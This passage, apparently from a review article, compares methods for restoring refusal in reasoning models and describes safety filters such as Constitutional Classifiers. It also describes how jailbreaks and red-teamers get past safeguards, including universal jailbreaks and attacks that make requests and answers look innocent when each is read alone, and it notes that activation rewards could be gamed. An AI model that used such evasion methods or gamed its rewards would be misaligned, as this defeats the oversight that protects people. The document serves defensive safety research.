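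Luo and colleagues tested CRAFT on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter model, using StrongREJECT and another set of harmful requests, JailbreakBench. They report average improvements of 82.1% in the safety of reasoning and 89.6% in the safety of answers. Both are relative reductions in harm scores, where lower is better. They give no formula, but averaging the scores in their results table over both models and both tests comes very close:

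| | Before | After CRAFT | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score, reasoning | 0.655 | 0.117 | 0.538 | 82.1% |
| Harm score, answers | 0.436 | 0.044 | 0.392 | 89.9% |

Averaging the four separate relative reductions gives 82.0% for reasoning and 89.7% for answers, so the published figures hold under either method, but they are easy to misread. The reasoning score is the share of chains of thought with harmful content, so the safe share rose from about 35% to 88%, or 54 percentage points. Answers improved more in relative terms but less in absolute terms because they were safer to begin with. The strongest competing method, which replaces unsafe reasoning steps with safer ones and trains the model to prefer the result, had already reached 0.145 for reasoning and 0.069 for answers, so CRAFT leads it by about 3 percentage points on both.

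Luo and colleagues used the StrongREJECT score both as a training reward for CRAFT and as the main test of its answers, which could inflate its results. They therefore repeated the JailbreakBench evaluation with Llama-Guard. CRAFT still had the lowest average harm score for both models, though two other methods did slightly better on the 8-billion-parameter model's answers.

The rewards for activations seem to account for much of the reduction in harm. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the average harm score was 0.099 with the full method, 0.279 without the answer reward, 0.353 without the reward for safe activations and 0.371 without the consistency reward. Luo and colleagues describe the rise from 0.099 to 0.371 as a 27.2% increase, but it is an increase of 27.2 percentage points. Calculated the same way as their headline figures, it would be 275%.

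They also offer a proof that training cannot settle on a model whose answers look safe while its activations look unsafe. The proof assumes that the model's activations can change slightly without changing any of the text it writes. But under that assumption, training could also increase the consistency reward by making the activations look safer while the chain of thought stayed just as harmful, so the proof doesn't rule out gaming the reward. The better evidence is that GPT-4o, which checked the chains of thought themselves, found far less harmful content in them after training.

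Luo and colleagues also report an 8.0% average gain in mathematics and programming, which is surprising because the training prompts were chosen for safety. Most scores rose. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 91.8% to 98.9%, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking's fell from 95.2% to 93.8%. Luo and colleagues suggest that practice at high-quality reasoning carries over to other tasks, but they did not test this explanation. CRAFT is harder to reuse than a dataset or a written reward, because activations differ so much between model families that each family needs its own centres and safety estimator.

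## Can refusal be restored with small changes to the first words or the activations?

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change how a model writes its whole response. Peng and colleagues' experiment with borrowed openings suggests that a smaller change might be enough to restore refusal, since the first 200 words of a chain of thought could halve a model's safety rate. Several teams have looked for the exact points in a response where refusal fails and tried to repair only those.

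### A drop at the first token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared three of DeepSeek's distilled models with instruct models from the same families. They needed a way to measure how strongly a model leans towards refusing at each token. In the instruct models, they identified the attention heads that contribute most to refusal. (An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one.) They switched these heads off and recorded how the activations changed in each layer. The reverse of that change gives the layer's refusal direction, v. If h is the activation in a layer and the model has L layers, then at each token:

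refusal strength = (h₁ · v₁ + h₂ · v₂ + … + h_L · v_L) ÷ L

The directions came from instruct models, so the team checked that they also worked in reasoning models. Pushing the 8-billion-parameter model's activations along these directions cut harmful answers from 45% to 21%, and pushing them the opposite way raised the rate to 75%.

Instruct and reasoning models had fairly similar refusal strength while reading a harmful request. At the first token they wrote, refusal strength stayed high in the instruct models and dropped in the reasoning models. Yang and colleagues measure this collapse as the growth in the gap between the two models, divided by the average size of the four strengths (each model's before and at the first token). Suppose the instruct model's strength is 2.0 at both points, while the reasoning model's falls from 1.8 to 0.2. The gap grows from 0.2 to 1.8 and the average of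 the four strengths is 1.5, so the collapse is 1.6 ÷ 1.5, or about 107%.

The measured collapse in refusal strength was 189% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 100% for the 14-billion one and 20% for the 7-billion one. The 20% figure fits the theory poorly, because the 7-billion-parameter model gives more harmful answers than the 8-billion one. However, DeepSeek built the 7-billion-parameter model on a mathematics version of Qwen, so the instruct model it is compared with is a looser match. The 8-billion-parameter model's refusal strength also fell on harmless requests, and the vast majority of responses to harmful requests began with "Okay" or "Alright", including some that ended in a refusal. The drop may largely reflect a habit of starting every chain of thought by agreeing to work on the problem, and a model can still refuse after doing that.

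Changing the first words gives better evidence that they matter. Yang and colleagues forced the models to start with a fixed phrase and measured harmful answers on StrongREJECT.

| Change at the first token | Distilled 7B | Distilled 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| "Please think safety first." | 15.7% | 7.4% |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 24.6% | 10.5% |
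| Refusal direction added to the activations | 15.0% | 7.4% |

A single word worked better than the longest sentence. The last row involves no safety phrase, which suggests that the loss of refusal strength itself contributes to the problem.

### SAFEPATH: eight tokens and a few minutes of training

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, had already built a training method around the longest of these phrases. The model learns to begin its chain of thought with "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. The phrase is eight tokens long, and for a harmful prompt x the training loss covers only those tokens:

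loss = −[log P(t₁ given x) + log P(t₂ given x, t₁) + … + log P(t₈ given x, t₁ … t₇)]

The loss excludes everything after the eighth token, and the training example leaves the chain of thought open. The model therefore has to work out on its own how safety considerations apply to the request.

SAFEPATH trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 400 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak in 4.1 minutes. It trained the 8-billion-parameter model in 1.5 minutes on 40 harmful prompts and 40 mathematics problems with worked solutions, included to protect the model's ordinary reasoning. Jeung and colleagues report that training the larger model this way was 296 times faster than with DirectRefusal and 314 times faster than with SafeChain. Most of that difference comes from the number of training steps, because they ran the two older methods for 10,000 steps and SAFEPATH for 20. STAR-1 needed only 45 minutes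 on eight graphics cards for a model of this size, so in practice SAFEPATH saves less than an hour over the best fine-tuning data.

| Harmful answers | 7B: before | 7B: after | 8B: before | 8B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 49.2% | 10.4% | 37.3% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails | 41.4% | 12.7% | 36.2% | 7.7% |
| Average of these two | 45.3% | 11.6% | 36.8% | 3.9% |
| Average of five jailbreak attacks | 45.1% | 12.4% | 52.6% | 8.8% |

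Jeung and colleagues summarise the results on direct requests as relative reductions of 74.5% and 90.0%, though the table gives 89.5% for the second. The absolute reductions are almost the same, at 33.8 and 32.9 percentage points, so the 8-billion-parameter model's relative reduction is larger mainly because it started from a lower rate. Its score of zero comes from only 60 StrongREJECT prompts, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%. PAIR remained the most effective of the five attacks, succeeding 26% to 28% of the time.

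Other teams have since trained their own SAFEPATH models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues measured a fall on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 6.4%. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a different judge and measured a fall from 66.0% to 25.6%. The method clearly works at this size, but its measured effect depends on who trains and scores the model.

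The trained model also repeats the reminder later in its reasoning, without being trained to. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote the phrase an average of 1.71 times per response on StrongREJECT and more than eight times under PAIR. Jeung and colleagues interpret this as the model returning to safety whenever its reasoning starts to drift. They may be right, but a few responses stuck in a loop could also produce an average above eight.

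The phrase "Let's think about safety first" appeared 0.22 times per problem on MATH-500, so the training also affects responses to harmless questions, and the wording matters. When Jeung and colleagues trained the model to open with "I think it's a harmful request" instead, harmful answers on BeaverTails fell further, to 2.7%. But the model also used this opening on mathematics problems and then gave up on them. It scored 47.6% on MATH-500, compared with 84.0% for SAFEPATH and 90.4% before training. "Let's think about safety first" does less harm on mathematics problems because the model can consider safety, find nothing wrong and go on to solve the problem.

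### The version without training

The simplest variant inserts the same sentence at the start of the chain of thought and changes no parameters. Jeung and colleagues compared it with closing the chain of thought immediately, which makes the model answer without reasoning. The harm figures are averages over StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, and the reasoning figures are averages over AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500.

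| Distilled model | Harm: before | Harm: reminder | Harm: no reasoning | Reasoning: before | Reasoning: reminder | Reasoning: no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.0% | 38.9% | 6.9% | 52.2% | 49.5% | 37.0% |
| 7B | 45.3% | 18.5% | 4.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 47.3% |
| 8B | 36.8% | 15.3% | 4.1% | 62.7% | 62.2% | 57.2% |
| 14B | 32.9% | 13.3% | 4.3% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 45.5% |
| 32B | 25.9% | 11.8% | 3.0% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 55.2% |

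The reminder removed more than half of the harmful answers at every size except the smallest, with little change in average reasoning. Perhaps the 1.5-billion-parameter model is too weak to make much use of the reminder. A similar sentence at the end of the chain of thought was much less effective, leaving StrongREJECT harm scores 30.4 points higher for the 7-billion-parameter model and 18.1 points higher for the 8-billion one.

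### SafeToken: training a single embedding

A token made to restore refusal might work better than an ordinary word. A model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. Yang and colleagues added a new token to the vocabulary, placed it at the end of the prompt and trained only its embedding, which has 3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

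The embedding starts as a copy of the one for "Safety". Training uses 1,000 examples prepared the same way as STAR-1's, and adjusts the embedding until the model is likely to write the safe reasoning that follows the token. This takes a few minutes on one graphics card. With the token added, the 8-billion-parameter model's refusal strength no longer collapsed and stayed higher through the rest of the reasoning.

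| Harmful answers | 7B: StrongREJECT | 7B: WildJailbreak | 8B: StrongREJECT | 8B: WildJailbreak | Qwen3-8B: StrongREJECT | Qwen3-8B: WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 49.2% | 52.7% | 37.3% | 50.8% | 5.8% | 39.8% |
| SafeToken | 4.8% | 24.9% | 2.2% | 23.2% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| SAFEPATH | 6.4% | 17.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 14.7% |
| STAR-1 | 0.2% | 15.1% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |

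On direct requests, SafeToken nearly matches full fine-tuning on STAR-1, but it is the weakest of the three methods on disguised requests for every model. Yang and colleagues suggest that disguises keep the model from recognising the harm, and that SafeToken can't fix this because it helps the model act on harm it has already recognised. The SAFEPATH model that scored 0.8% also refused about three quarters of the harmless questions in XSTest.

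The token's position matters a great deal. When Yang and colleagues trained a token the same way but put it at the start of the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 41.9% of StrongREJECT requests, slightly more than with no token.

SafeToken and the training-free reminder both work only if someone adds text to every request. A company that serves the model can do this automatically, but anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the text out and use the original model.

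### Deciding before the reasoning starts

Answering without reasoning made all five models in Jeung and colleagues' test much safer but much worse at reasoning. Chen and colleagues designed PreSafe to keep the safety while restoring the reasoning. It uses the model's behaviour with reasoning switched off as a teacher for the same model with reasoning switched on.

The training has three steps. The team first records which requests the non-reasoning model refuses. They then train a small text classifier on those decisions, so that it can quickly estimate a refusal probability for many more requests. Finally, they fine-tune the reasoning model to refuse harmful requests outright and to reason as usual about harmless ones, while a temporary component called a linear head tries to predict the classifier's estimate from the model's activations on the prompt. If p is the classifier's estimate and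 q is the head's prediction, the extra loss is:

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

The head can predict well only if the activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones before the reasoning begins, so training pushes the model to represent that difference more clearly. Chen and colleagues then discard the head and the classifier, so the finished model needs no extra computation to run.

| Distilled model | Version | StrongREJECT: harmful | WildJailbreak: harmful | AIME 2024: correct |
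|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Reasoning on | 70.9% | 79.6% | 50.0% |
| 7B | Reasoning off | 3.1% | 24.8% | 19.3% |
| 7B | PreSafe | 3.4% | 24.4% | 46.0% |
| 8B | Reasoning on | 32.3% | 71.1% | 40.0% |
| 8B | Reasoning off | 3.6% | 27.0% | 14.0% |
| 8B | PreSafe | 0.0% | 20.8% | 47.3% |
| 14B | Reasoning on | 53.7% | 66.8% | 56.7% |
| 14B | Reasoning off | 0.5% | 14.5% | 21.1% |
| 14B | PreSafe | 0.1% | 1.8% | 49.3% |

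Chen and colleagues conclude that safety degrades only once a model starts to reason. The table mostly supports this, although even without reasoning the models answered 15% to 27% of disguised requests. PreSafe kept nearly all of the teacher's safety and most of the mathematical ability. AIME scores changed by about two problems in either direction, which could easily be chance.

In PreSafe's main experiment, two other safe models guided the training of six reasoning models, and harmful answers to WildJailbreak's disguised requests fell from 51–64% to 14–25%. Without the linear head, the 7-billion-parameter model still answered 53.6% of these requests, compared with 18.8% for the full method. PreSafe's examples for harmful requests are bare refusals. Wang and colleagues found with STAR-1 that bare refusals alone teach a reasoning model little, so much of the benefit must come from something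 else.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeKey*, used a similar head but placed the decision slightly later. They noticed that a reasoning model usually starts by restating the request, and the next sentence often indicates whether it will refuse or comply. "Hmm, this is concerning" tends to precede a refusal, and a sentence about how to approach the task tends to precede compliance. In 30 responses they checked by hand, this key sentence indicated the outcome 87% of the time for the distilled 8-billion-parameter model, and every time after fine-tuning on STAR-1.

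The restatement often gives a disguised request away. Zhou and colleagues took 148 restatements from cases where a jailbreak had succeeded against the fine-tuned model, and asked the same model to judge the original request from the restatement alone. It called 80.4% of them unsafe. (All of them were, so this test can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm.)

SafeKey adds two training signals to fine-tuning on STAR-1, both aimed at the key sentence. For the first, linear heads use the activations on the prompt and the restatement to predict whether the request is safe. For the second, the model writes the key sentence with the original request hidden, so that it learns to rely on its own restatement. The table gives average rates of harmful responses over six tests, including three kinds of jailbreak.

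| Distilled model | STAR-1 | With hidden request | With linear heads | With both (SafeKey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6% | 24.8% | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 8B | 23.2% | 22.3% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 14B | 17.6% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 11.1% |

The heads account for nearly all the improvement. Two teams using different training data have therefore found that a training signal on early activations adds protection that imitating text does not. But SafeKey's models also refused 4 to 7 percentage points more of the harmless questions in XSTest than models trained on STAR-1 alone.

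### The refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* puts the failure at the other end of the chain of thought. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's last-layer activation h and estimates the probability that the model will refuse:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are learned during training. After training on 256 examples, the probe predicted refusals with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then applied it to every token in responses to harmful requests. In models with poor safety, the probe's score rose as the model reasoned and levelled off about as high as in safer models from the same family. It then fell abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer, where the model writes the fixed text that closes its chain of thought. Safer models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

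This is hard to reconcile with a collapse at the first token, especially as both teams studied the distilled 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. If refusal has already collapsed when the reasoning starts, it shouldn't be high in the middle. But Yang and colleagues average over all layers and compare each model with an instruct model, while the probe uses only the last layer and was trained on the final tokens of its examples. The probe's scores halfway through a chain of thought are therefore less certain, and a high score there may partly reflect that the model is discussing harm. Both drops could still be real, since each occurs where the model switches from one part of its output to the next.

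To find the cause of the cliff, the researchers took each attention head's output at the point of the drop and ran it through the probe separately. Most heads had little effect, but a few pushed strongly against refusal. Switching off the worst 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Since nothing else in the model changed, this is causal evidence that these heads help suppress refusal. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) also traced refusal to attention heads, but the heads they found make refusal possible by shifting attention away from the chain of thought.

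Switching off heads isn't necessarily a good repair. A head can have several functions, so removing it may damage unrelated skills, and other parts of the model can compensate for the loss. The researchers note both problems, and they switched off at most 3% of heads when generating answers because removing more can make the text incoherent.

They used the cliff to choose training data instead. Each example's score is the height of the plateau minus the refusal score just before the answer. If the probe gives 0.9 during the reasoning and 0.2 at the end, the example scores 0.7. They fine-tuned the two distilled models on the 700 highest-scoring of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples, about 1.7%.

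| Training data | JailbreakBench: 8B | JailbreakBench: 7B | WildJailbreak: 8B | WildJailbreak: 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by Llama-Guard | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 chosen by the cliff | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The models trained on 700 examples gave two to six times as many harmful answers as those trained on everything, though the absolute differences were small and the paper calls the results comparable. The table also lacks a comparison with 700 examples chosen at random. Cao and colleagues found that a random 500 examples worked about as well as their full dataset, so it isn't clear how much selecting examples by the cliff helped.

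### A check between the reasoning and the answer

If refusal fails just before the answer, a safety check naturally belongs there. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, add one with a method called Safe Trigger. They collected harmful requests that two models had answered, showed each model the request again with its own reasoning, and asked whether that reasoning had considered safety enough. DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter model identified the risk in 70% to 88% of direct requests and 45% of disguised ones.

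Safe Trigger trains the model to carry out this review itself. After its normal reasoning, the model writes a short marked passage on whether the request is harmful, whether the reasoning took this into account, and how to answer. A third of the 30,000 training prompts are ordinary requests without the passage, so the model learns to skip it for such requests. All the training examples come from the model's own outputs.

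A further stage uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Miao and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 20,000 jailbreak prompts. They ranked every safe response above every unsafe one, and ranked equally safe responses higher if they included a check. They trained only on prompts whose best and worst responses differed enough.

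For the distilled 8-billion-parameter model, average attack success fell by 24.65 on direct requests and 36.72 on jailbreaks. The paper prints both figures with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. Direct requests went from about 33% to 8%, and jailbreaks from about 46% to 9%. The 70-billion-parameter model, a size that few of these studies reach, started from lower rates and ended with almost no harmful answers:

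| Distilled 70B | AdvBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| STAR-1 | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| SAFEPATH | 21.0% | 29.0% |
| Safe Trigger | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Safe Trigger's lead over the other methods is probably overstated. Miao and colleagues trained with LoRA, and their version of STAR-1 left the 8-billion-parameter model answering 39.2% of WildJailbreak requests, compared with 17.8% for Safe Trigger. Yang and colleagues started from almost the same rate, also used Llama-Guard as the judge, and got the rate down to 7.8% with STAR-1. Weak training of the competing methods may also explain why SAFEPATH had so little effect on the 70-billion-parameter model.

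A PreSafe model refuses before it has written anything, so there is no harmful reasoning to read. Safe Trigger leaves the chain of thought unchanged and steers only the answer, which helps little when users can see the reasoning. But a Safe Trigger model can use its whole chain of thought to recognize a disguised harmful request. The safety check also rarely appears on ordinary requests, and responses to those were about as long as before.

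### Cost, and combining methods

The lightest methods mostly save training time. SAFEPATH and SafeToken train in minutes, but a SAFEPATH model takes about as long to run as the original. On three reasoning tests, the 7-billion-parameter model took 12% less time and the 8-billion one took 6% more. Selecting data by the cliff takes more compute than the 700 selected examples suggest, because the model has to reason through every candidate before it can be scored. Safe Trigger also takes a lot of compute, since it uses 50,000 prompts and samples four responses to each of the 20,000 in its second stage.

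These methods take little effort to apply, which would matter more if they could also add to the protection that fine-tuning gives. SafeKey's signals added protection at all three model sizes, but they have to be part of the fine-tuning run. Yang and colleagues tried adding SafeToken to models already fine-tuned with SAFEPATH or STAR-1.

| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | SAFEPATH | SAFEPATH + SafeToken | STAR-1 | STAR-1 + SafeToken |
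|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B | 17.6% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Distilled 8B | 0.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.5% | 4.9% |

The combination helped the 7-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-8B, with larger gains on top of SAFEPATH. For the distilled 8-billion-parameter model, it removed much of SAFEPATH's protection against disguised requests, possibly because SafeToken occupies the position where that model had learned to start its reminder, making the reminder less likely. Two repairs to the same few tokens can evidently interfere with each other, so a developer who combines them would have to test each pairing on the specific model.

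## What can a separate filter do that the model's own refusal cannot?

The methods so far all change the model or the text it starts from, so each could weaken the model's reasoning. A developer can instead add a filter, a separate classifier that reads the request, the chain of thought or the answer and blocks what it labels harmful. The filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so a request that passes gets the same response it would have got without it.

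A filter still takes computing power, can delay the response, and blocks some harmless requests by mistake. Those mistakes can look like a safety tax. If a filter blocks a harmless chemistry question from GPQA, for example, the user gets no answer, however well the model reasons.

### Training a filter from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe the best-known filters of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The researchers start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories help limit over-refusal.

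A language model without safety training then writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and reword these examples, add known kinds of jailbreak, and mix in ordinary harmless text. They fine-tune two language models on this data to act as filters. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each token, the second filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading at once. If the rules change, Anthropic can retrain the filters without changing the main model.

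Setting a filter's threshold is difficult because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of them but also blocks 5% of the harmless ones will stop 90 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones. If it blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests, it would stop about 50 of them.

### Two systems with different results

The paper's main results come from two systems. The first was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic tested it by red-teaming, offering people up to $15,000 to break it with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it in total.

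Sharma and colleagues graded 113 reports, and none got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model gave. Nine got more than six answers at that standard. When they required full detail, no report got more than five.

The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The paper illustrates the point with a similar calculation. Real attackers could try again or fill the gaps from other sources, so their chances would be better.

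However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. The second system used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. On automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the filters increased compute by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was larger for questions about chemistry. When the team applied the improved method to the broader set of weapons, the filters refused about 1.74% of traffic. The human red-teamers attacked only the prototype, so the paper doesn't show that one system can both withstand them and refuse little ordinary traffic.

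The paper also compares filters with trained refusal directly, using a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and request filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Trained refusal contributed little here, probably because many red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. The filters removed nearly all of the remaining harmful answers. But the model had ordinary safety training from before reasoning models were common. Refusal might contribute more in a model that reasons about written policies, as OpenAI's o1 does.

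### A cheaper successor

The older design's two filters worked separately, and some attackers found ways to make the request and the answer each look innocent when read alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This took 50% more compute to run, so they looked for ways to reduce the compute.

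The first reduction in compute came from using two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks everything and sends anything suspicious to one that uses more. The first-stage classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't block anything itself.

The second was to use a linear probe for the first stage, similar to the one that revealed the refusal cliff. The probe reads activations that the main model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

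Training the probe requires some care. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often starts with harmless text, and ordinary training would teach the probe to suspect those openings too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give more weight to the positions where the averaged score z is high:

weight at one position = exp(z) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all positions

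If three positions in a text score −3, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. So the probe learns mainly from the passage that looks harmful and can treat the opening as harmless.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the decision depends on both classifiers:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, partly because their errors are more independent.

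The table compares the four designs. A serious failure means that an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost, relative to older design | Serious failures | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
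| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, but the final system still uses about 29 times less compute than the older design. If the older design still added roughly 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

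The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the difference must come from something other than the new architecture, such as the choice of thresholds.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testing found only one serious failure in 198,000 queries. The older design's failure rate would have produced about four, so the difference could be luck. The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

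Even a successful attack can leave the attacker with less accurate answers. Two of the disguises that worked against the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

### Guard models for the chain of thought

A filter that checks only the answer misses any harmful material in the reasoning before it. In the StrongREJECT results from Jiang and colleagues, harmful reasoning was followed by a harmful answer about 61% of the time, compared with about 4% for safe reasoning. In the other 39% of cases with harmful reasoning, the answer was safe. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes such cases to the model's ability to reflect on what it has written and change course, and to training that mostly rewards the final answer, the problem that SAVeR² tries to address.

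Guard models, the general name for classifiers such as Llama-Guard, find reasoning harder to judge than answers. Li and colleagues tested six moderation tools on answers and chains of thought that three experts had labelled. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the tool flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

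Every tool scored lower on reasoning. The first version of Llama-Guard dropped the most, by 35.2 points, and Llama-Guard 4 dropped by 15 to 22 points, depending on which model wrote the text. The tools often missed harmful steps in the middle of a long chain of thought that ended safely. *TRACE* also found that reasoning was the hardest part to judge, and that 14 of 18 guard models were best at judging prompts. These errors also affect experiments that use guard models as judges.

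ReasoningShield is a pair of guard models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on chains of thought. Three larger models labelled 7,000 examples by going through the reasoning sentence by sentence. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the guards on the examples to which all three gave the same label, then used direct preference optimization on the harder ones. The guards output an explanation and a label of "safe", "potentially harmful" or "harmful", so a company can decide how to treat the middle category.

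| Guard model | F1: reasoning from open models | F1: reasoning from commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard 4 | 56.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o, Llama-Guard instructions | 76.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o, ReasoningShield instructions | 87.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ReasoningShield instructions | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| ReasoningShield, 3B | 91.8% | 81.4% |

ReasoningShield's headline lead over GPT-4o is about 16 points, but it shrinks to 4 when GPT-4o gets the same instructions. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the guard to examine each step. On reasoning from commercial models, which was not in the training data, Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better than ReasoningShield. However, the 1-billion-parameter version of ReasoningShield runs ten times as fast as Qwen2.5-72B and needs 2.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 135.

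Li and colleagues took most of their test requests from safety datasets, so the F1 scores don't show how often the guards would interrupt ordinary users. If harmful requests are rare in real traffic, a guard that is right 90% of the time on a balanced test could still raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Models that anyone can download

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can put a filter between the model and its users. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without a filter. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore tests open-weight models without safety classifiers. It also distinguishes refusals by a service from refusals by a model.

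Hosting a model doesn't guarantee that its filter is working. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In the 2025 red-teaming, Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

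Trained refusal stays with the weights when someone downloads them, although further fine-tuning can remove it. A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model's hacking ability growing as a side effect of broader training. The company removed security-related material from the general training data and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept ordinary programming.

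Moonshot then compared versions with and without the removal on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores of 90.5% without the removal and 81% with it. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%, so removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Learning to program probably teaches a model much of what hacking requires, so the rest of the increase would be hard to prevent without harming useful abilities.

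This loss differs from a safety tax because Moonshot intended it. It still affects harmless users, since people who defend software also need to find its flaws. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general programming test, close to the leading commercial models. That score doesn't show whether the removal also reduced ordinary programming ability, because there is no matching score for the version trained on everything. The hacking test also doesn't measure how easily someone could train the missing skill back into the downloaded model.

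### Choosing a filter, trained refusal or both

For an open-weight model, a developer has to rely mainly on trained refusal, perhaps also removing some training data that teaches the most dangerous skills. For a hosted model, a filter makes the most sense when the harm is severe and the forbidden material is narrow enough to describe in rules, as with chemical weapons. The developer can also adjust the filter without retraining the model.

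Even in a narrow field, harmful requests can be hard to distinguish from harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, Anthropic changed the model's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. The company continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology, which has both harmful and beneficial uses.

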